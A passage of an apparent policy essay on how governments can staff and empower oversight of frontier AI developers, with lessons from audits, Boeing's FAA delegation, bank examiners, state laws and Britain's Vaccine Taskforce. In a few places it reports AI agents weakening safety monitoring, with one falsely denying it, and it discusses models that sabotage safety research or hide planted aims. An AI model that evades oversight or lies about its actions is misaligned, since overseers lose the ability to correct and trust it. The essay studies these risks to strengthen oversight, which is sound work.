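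Letting companies choose who evaluates them is also dangerous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's, one of these agencies, gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment covering 473 factories. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the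 pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

AI regulators could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. The repeat measurements are harder to copy, because a second team can put an instrument in a chimney and learn what the auditor should have reported, but no instrument shows whether a model is aligned.

Illinois will soon provide some evidence on how private audits work for AI. In July 2026 it became the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Annual audits suit companies whose practices change slowly, but if METR's trend continues, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow about tenfold between audits. An annual audit could still show whether a company keeps proper records and follows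 its own safety policy, but handing alignment research to AI would need a separate review.

A government also has to decide who counts as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors that the White House Accord relies on. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so a licensing requirement would probably bring it business. The question is still a good one, because an accountancy firm may know how to check that a company followed a procedure without knowing whether the procedure would detect a deceptive model.

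### Another country's institute

A government can also rely on testers who work for a friendly government. Britain pays for AISI, the companies give it access voluntarily, and other governments can use its findings. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before release, which benefited the model's users in every country.

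Official institutes can use secret national security information that AI companies and private evaluators don't have. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, so other countries can run many of the same tests without writing their own software. An international network of official institutes began in 2024, and its ten founding members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer in December that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

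In September the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust", but the request makes that look optimistic. A third country that relied on AISI would have lost its source of findings too, because of a dispute it had no part in. Britain can also withhold a result, for instance if publishing it would reveal how to attack a model.

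A less obvious risk is that governments will borrow from the same few experts and share their mistakes. If three governments all trust METR and METR overlooks a problem, all three will miss it. Their approvals amount to only one piece of evidence because they rest on the same investigation. Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards, and governments have good reason to pay for evaluators that use different methods.

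### How the FAA borrowed from Boeing

Aviation has relied on borrowed experts for decades. Engineers who work for aircraft makers approve many parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, because the agency could never employ enough specialists to check every component. The FAA used to appoint many of these engineers individually, and they reported directly to it. From 2009, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing selected the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in the programme, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

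Both MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA left much of the assessment to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that FAA staff hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Because information about it had reached separate groups in fragments, few people could see the combined effect of the changes. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded closer scrutiny if they had known the full details.

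The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, also described conflicts of interest. In 2016, Boeing surveyed engineers who acted for the FAA, and 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. It also found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's urging.

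American airlines had an excellent safety record under earlier versions of the system, so these findings don't show that delegation always fails. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as an effective part of certification. Congress kept the system but changed it at the end of that year. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects and give them FAA advisers, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work.

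METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's engineers were, since Anthropic doesn't employ them and can't block their conclusions. Transluce is somewhere in between, because OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may come in. The FAA's failure to understand MCAS is the more worrying precedent. The FAA couldn't ask about a change it hadn't noticed, and a government that reads only an evaluator's summary could similarly miss a change in how a company trains its models.

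### Examiners who work in the bank

Anthropic prefers the model of bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, stations examiners permanently at the largest ones. Fees from the banks fund the OCC, but the examiners are federal employees. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank can't redact what they report to their superiors. The public usually sees neither the records nor the reports. METR can tell the public much more than a bank examiner can, but it lacks the government authority to demand a document or order an AI company to change anything.

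Examiners who spend years in one bank may come to see its risks as the bank does, a problem economists call regulatory capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks after they started the job.

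A regulator with many examiners can still fail to act on warning signs. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at the bank and had received reports showing that the traders were breaking their risk limits, but had failed to follow them up.

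One remedy is to rotate examiners between banks, and the OCC announced a formal programme for this in 2014. AI evaluators could rotate too, but few people can do the job, and companies will resist showing their training methods to someone who has just studied a rival's. The evaluators may also share the companies' outlook before they arrive, since many come from the same research community. A government could send its own staff to work beside the evaluators for short periods, and have someone who has never worked in the company review the conclusions.

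### What a government has to keep

A government that borrows expertise still has to choose its experts, question them and overrule them when they are wrong. Each of these tasks takes some skill, but much less than doing all the experts' work.

Officials could test evaluators before hiring them. They might train ten copies of a model, each with a fault that only the officials know about, and hire evaluators who find at least eight of the faults. An evaluator with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would pass about 5% of the time. The government would need a few people who can build such models and keep them secret. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the test is better at eliminating bad evaluators than at proving that one is good.

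To question the evaluators, officials need the complete evidence and the means to repeat part of the work. If 5% of an evaluator's test results are wrong, officials who rerun 60 of them, chosen at random, have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. This works for reproducible results, but for a judgment such as METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, officials would do better to ask a separate group that hasn't seen METR's answer.

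METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, which gives a rough basis for estimating the staff required. If each of the four judgments in a handoff took as much work, a full review of one company would take about 110 person-weeks, so ten people could do it in eleven weeks. In the same time, they could instead repeat about a third of the work at each of three companies. Judging whether a model has hidden aims is probably harder than measuring acceleration, so ten is a low estimate. Even at $500,000 each, ten such people would cost half of CAISSI's $10 million annual budget.

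A government needs legal power as well as knowledge to overrule an evaluator. It must be able to make the company wait while officials resolve a disagreement, and to appoint a different evaluator if they lose confidence in the current one. Officials must also have the right to recommend refusal even after a favourable report.

Government specialists may be ignored by their own superiors, as some at the FAA were. A law could require any agency to answer its specialists' written objections before approving a handoff of alignment research to AI systems, and to give both the objections and the answers to a legislative committee.

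## Can governments build their own expertise in time?

The ten or so specialists a government would need to review a handoff have to be in their jobs before the review starts. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, make a general case for preparing early. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but spend freely on information, staff and flexible legal powers, so that any later decision is competent.

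The case for building government expertise early rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI might, within ten years, change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what AI will be able to do or how best to manage it. The third is that governments will have to oversee AI because it has large military uses. The fourth is that oversight institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear danger will start too late.

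Winter and Bullock accept that much of the money may be wasted. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost of a measure, given what is at stake. Their main proposals are to:

- require companies to report risks to a government office and publish the less sensitive parts, with independent audits later
- protect employees who warn a federal agency about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law
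- write CAISSI into law, with more money and a wider remit
- let agencies define which models a law covers, because they can update a definition faster than a legislature can
- set security standards that make models harder to steal
- create a reserve corps of private-sector experts who could advise the government in an emergency
- leave state AI laws alone until there is a federal law to replace them

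Some of this would take companies very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

The plan separates building capacity from deciding to use it. A commenter on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, liked this separation but thought knowing when to act was the harder problem. That problem is serious for a handoff, which may cause no visible emergency. A government would also need the power to make the company wait, however good its staff and information.

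Winter and Bullock suggest a partial answer, which is to write rules that take effect only when a specified event happens. One such rule would require a review once AI systems do a set share of alignment research unchecked. It would cost companies very little until they neared that threshold. Winter and Bullock oppose a licensing system for AI development today, but this rule would not affect most development.

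### Could the capacity be misused, or decay?

Some libertarians worry that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals provide information rather than power over companies. They concede that flexible rules give more discretion to unelected officials.

They take deliberate abuse more seriously. In their view, the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers might be useful in a real emergency, but the danger of abuse is why they don't propose a large expansion of emergency powers. Skill at testing models is much harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down.

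A power to delay handoffs would be somewhere in between. A president could use it against a company they dislike, so the law should require written reasons and let the company appeal to a court.

Capacity can decay when it goes unused, a risk Winter and Bullock don't discuss. The US government handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. AI testers are less likely to get out of practice, because companies keep releasing new models for them to test. Rarely used capacity, such as a reserve corps whose members haven't examined a frontier model for two years, is more vulnerable. A government could keep that capacity ready by rehearsing a handoff review on an existing model.

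### Pay and hiring

The main US federal pay scale is capped at about $197,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times as much. Bullock mentions offers of $1 billion or more from Meta to top AI researchers.

No government will match those offers, but Britain has narrowed the gap a little. AISI adds a technical allowance to the normal civil service salary and has advertised research jobs paying up to about £145,000. That is still low for the industry, but it was enough for AISI to grow quickly.

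Hiring is also slow. The average US federal hire took 101 days in 2023, longer than METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. That December, the federal personnel office let agencies skip some of the usual steps when hiring AI specialists. By July 2024, the wider recruitment drive had recruited more than 200 people, though many went to help agencies use AI rather than to test frontier models.

A special hiring system can take years to build. In 2014, Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to create one for cybersecurity staff, with more freedom over pay, but the department did not open it to applicants until November 2021.

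New York was quicker, but its new AI oversight office still got its first full-time employee about nine months after the governor signed the law behind it. The state chose Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His experience is good preparation for enforcing reporting rules, but the office would need other people to judge whether a model is hiding something.

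### Security clearance and computing power

Getting a Top Secret clearance in the United States took about eight months on average in late 2024. One way to avoid this wait is to divide the work so that fewer people need a clearance. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, tested Claude for nuclear risks and then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations, which was right 96% of the time in early tests.

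Alignment testers may need to see fewer state secrets than people who test for nuclear or biological risks, but they would need to see more company secrets. A government has to convince companies that it can protect those secrets.

Ordinary tests don't require a government to own much computing power, because the company can run the model on its own machines. But testers need their own computers to train models with planted faults, or to keep their questions secret from the company. Britain announced the Isambard-AI supercomputer in September 2023 and opened it fully in July 2025. It cost £225 million, and researchers in many fields share its 5,400 or so advanced Nvidia chips.

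New York is trying something similar. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) announced a centre where more than 80 academic researchers will test advanced AI systems, using a $500 million public-private computing project called Empire AI. The state launched the centre only in November, so there are no results yet. Borrowing academics avoids some of the pay problem, since they keep their university jobs. Neither machine is big enough to repeat a frontier company's largest training runs, so officials would still depend on the company to find out how training had caused a fault.

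### Turnover and politics

Government testers will often leave for better-paid jobs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plans for turnover by hiring programme managers for only three to five years. It has recruited from universities and industry this way for decades, helped by permanent staff and contractors who remember what earlier managers learned. AI testing bodies could copy the fixed terms, but a tester who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to assess it leniently now. Banning testers from moving straight to a company they have just assessed would help, though it would put off some applicants.

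Political changes are harder to plan for, as CAISSI's rapid turnover of directors has shown. The traditional American remedy is an independent commission whose members the president can't dismiss at will. But as another reader of Bullock's article pointed out, the Supreme Court ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress would therefore have trouble protecting the head of a federal AI testing body from dismissal, though it could still guarantee the body's funding and require it to publish its findings.

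A state can provide steadier funding too. According to an analysis by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), large AI developers must share the running costs of New York's oversight office, so the office should depend less on each year's budget.

Politicians also change their minds in favour of oversight. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to alarm about rogue AI agents by reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. An agency that already had staff and a plan could make good use of such a change.

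### What California and New York require

Expert staff are of little use if they don't know what is happening inside the companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the first American state laws to require frontier developers to tell officials about serious risks. Under SB 53, companies design and disclose their own ways of managing risk, and public bodies check what they say. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents this as a way to gather evidence for later policy without committing to bad rules too early.

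The table compares the main reporting duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
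| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |

The last duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover models that only employees use, and the risk that a model will get around internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

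SB 53's weakness is that it lets companies decide what counts as good enough. A California Assembly analysis of a late draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for companies' disclosures. A company could comply by accurately describing a poor process. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough.

### Would a planned handoff show up?

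Officials would probably not learn in time that a company planned to let AI systems take over its alignment research. Neither law requires the company to announce such a plan. Officials are most likely to read about it in the confidential summaries, but only if the company has assessed the handoff as a possible cause of catastrophe. Even then, a handoff that began the day after one summary might go unreported for three months.

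The incident reports would help even less. A handoff isn't an incident, and bad alignment research may hurt nobody at first. Apart from cases involving injury or catastrophic harm, an event counts as an incident only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents weakened its safety monitoring this autumn, and one of them falsely denied it. That might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased.

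The threshold of 10^26 operations is a bigger problem because, on Kaplan's figures, most of 2026's Claude models seem to fall below it and so outside both laws. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents involving smaller models. A company could therefore hand its alignment research to a model that neither law covers.

An employee might reveal the plan. SB 53 prohibits companies from punishing employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, but Winter and Bullock point out that it protects only those whose work involves assessing or managing such risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for this limit. Other California law protects employees who report that their company has broken the law, but a handoff may be legal.

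New York's regulator could require each summary to state how much alignment research AI systems do without a person checking it. This wouldn't take a new law. DWT notes that the regulator can write rules "as needed", a broad power that SB 53 doesn't give California's agency. A company might challenge the requirement in court as going beyond the act. Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations are also small for companies of this size, and DWT thinks the federal government may challenge both state laws.

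New York will have few testers to interpret the safety reports it receives, and CAISI, which has skilled testers, has no legal right to such reports. New York's law does allow the state to pass the summaries on to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange safety reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use.

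### Can AI make up for the shortage of people?

AI already does much of the work of testing AI. AISI adapted Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, to study whether models sabotage safety research. In Petri, one AI model simulates the tested model's users and tools, and another grades the conversation. This lets a small team examine far more conversations than its members could read.

AI can also search for hidden aims. In 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents a model in which researchers had planted a fault. A single agent identified the fault in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Today's models are much stronger and would presumably do better.

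Most public bodies have been slow to start using AI. In a survey by Britain's National Audit Office in autumn 2023, 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI. But use can grow fast once it begins. The US Government Accountability Office counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. AISI's researchers build AI tools themselves, so slow adoption is mainly a problem for the ordinary regulators who will receive companies' reports.

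Using an AI system to judge whether AI can be trusted is partly circular, because the reviewer may have the same fault as the system it reviews. The problem is smaller when the reviewer finds something, because a person can check the evidence, such as a transcript in which the model lied. If it reports that nothing is wrong, people have to trust the reviewer or search for themselves. AI reviewers can therefore help officials much more with finding reasons to refuse a handoff than with justifying approval.

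Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss it about 11% of the time, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring the chance that they all miss it below 10%.

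A government could reduce the overlap by using AI reviewers from several developers, including older models whose behaviour people know well. It could also test the reviewers on planted faults, as it would human evaluators. Neither step helps much with conceptual research, which AI models judged poorly in the *TASTE* study.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

Governments have occasionally built expertise quickly. Britain announced its Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April 2020 to secure vaccines against Covid-19, when no one knew whether any would work. In May the prime minister chose Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, to lead it. Critics objected that he had appointed her without an open competition. She worked unpaid and reported directly to him. Her team combined civil servants with drug-industry specialists, military planners and consultants.

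The taskforce backed several types of vaccine in case some failed, and a small panel of ministers could approve its purchases quickly. By December it had secured access to seven vaccines. On 8 December Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial, less than eight months after the taskforce began.

The government didn't keep all of this capacity. In 2022 it sold an unfinished national vaccine manufacturing centre and moved the taskforce's work into permanent health bodies. That year, Bingham complained to members of parliament that officials were dismantling much of what the taskforce had built.

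Britain has already copied some of this for AI. AISI grew out of an AI taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and modelled on the one for vaccines. The AI taskforce's first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, also reported directly to the prime minister. The United States has far more money and a larger pool of experts, but hasn't given CAISI the same political support. Any government could also pay for several methods of testing alignment, in case some don't work.

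Other conditions that helped governments with vaccines are missing for AI. Vaccine makers had a strong reason to cooperate because they wanted government contracts. An AI company has little to gain from asking permission to hand alignment research to its AI systems, unless the law requires it. Alignment tests also don't give a clear result the way vaccine trials do.

The taskforce could also rely on Britain's medicines regulator to decide whether a vaccine was safe. The regulator grew out of a committee that the government set up in 1963, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. It began reviewing the Pfizer-BioNTech data on 1 October 2020, while the trial was still running, and authorised the vaccine on 2 December. It could move that fast because it already had experienced staff, legal powers and accepted standards of evidence. The nearest British equivalent for alignment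 is AISI, which is three years old and has experienced staff but lacks legal powers and accepted standards of evidence.
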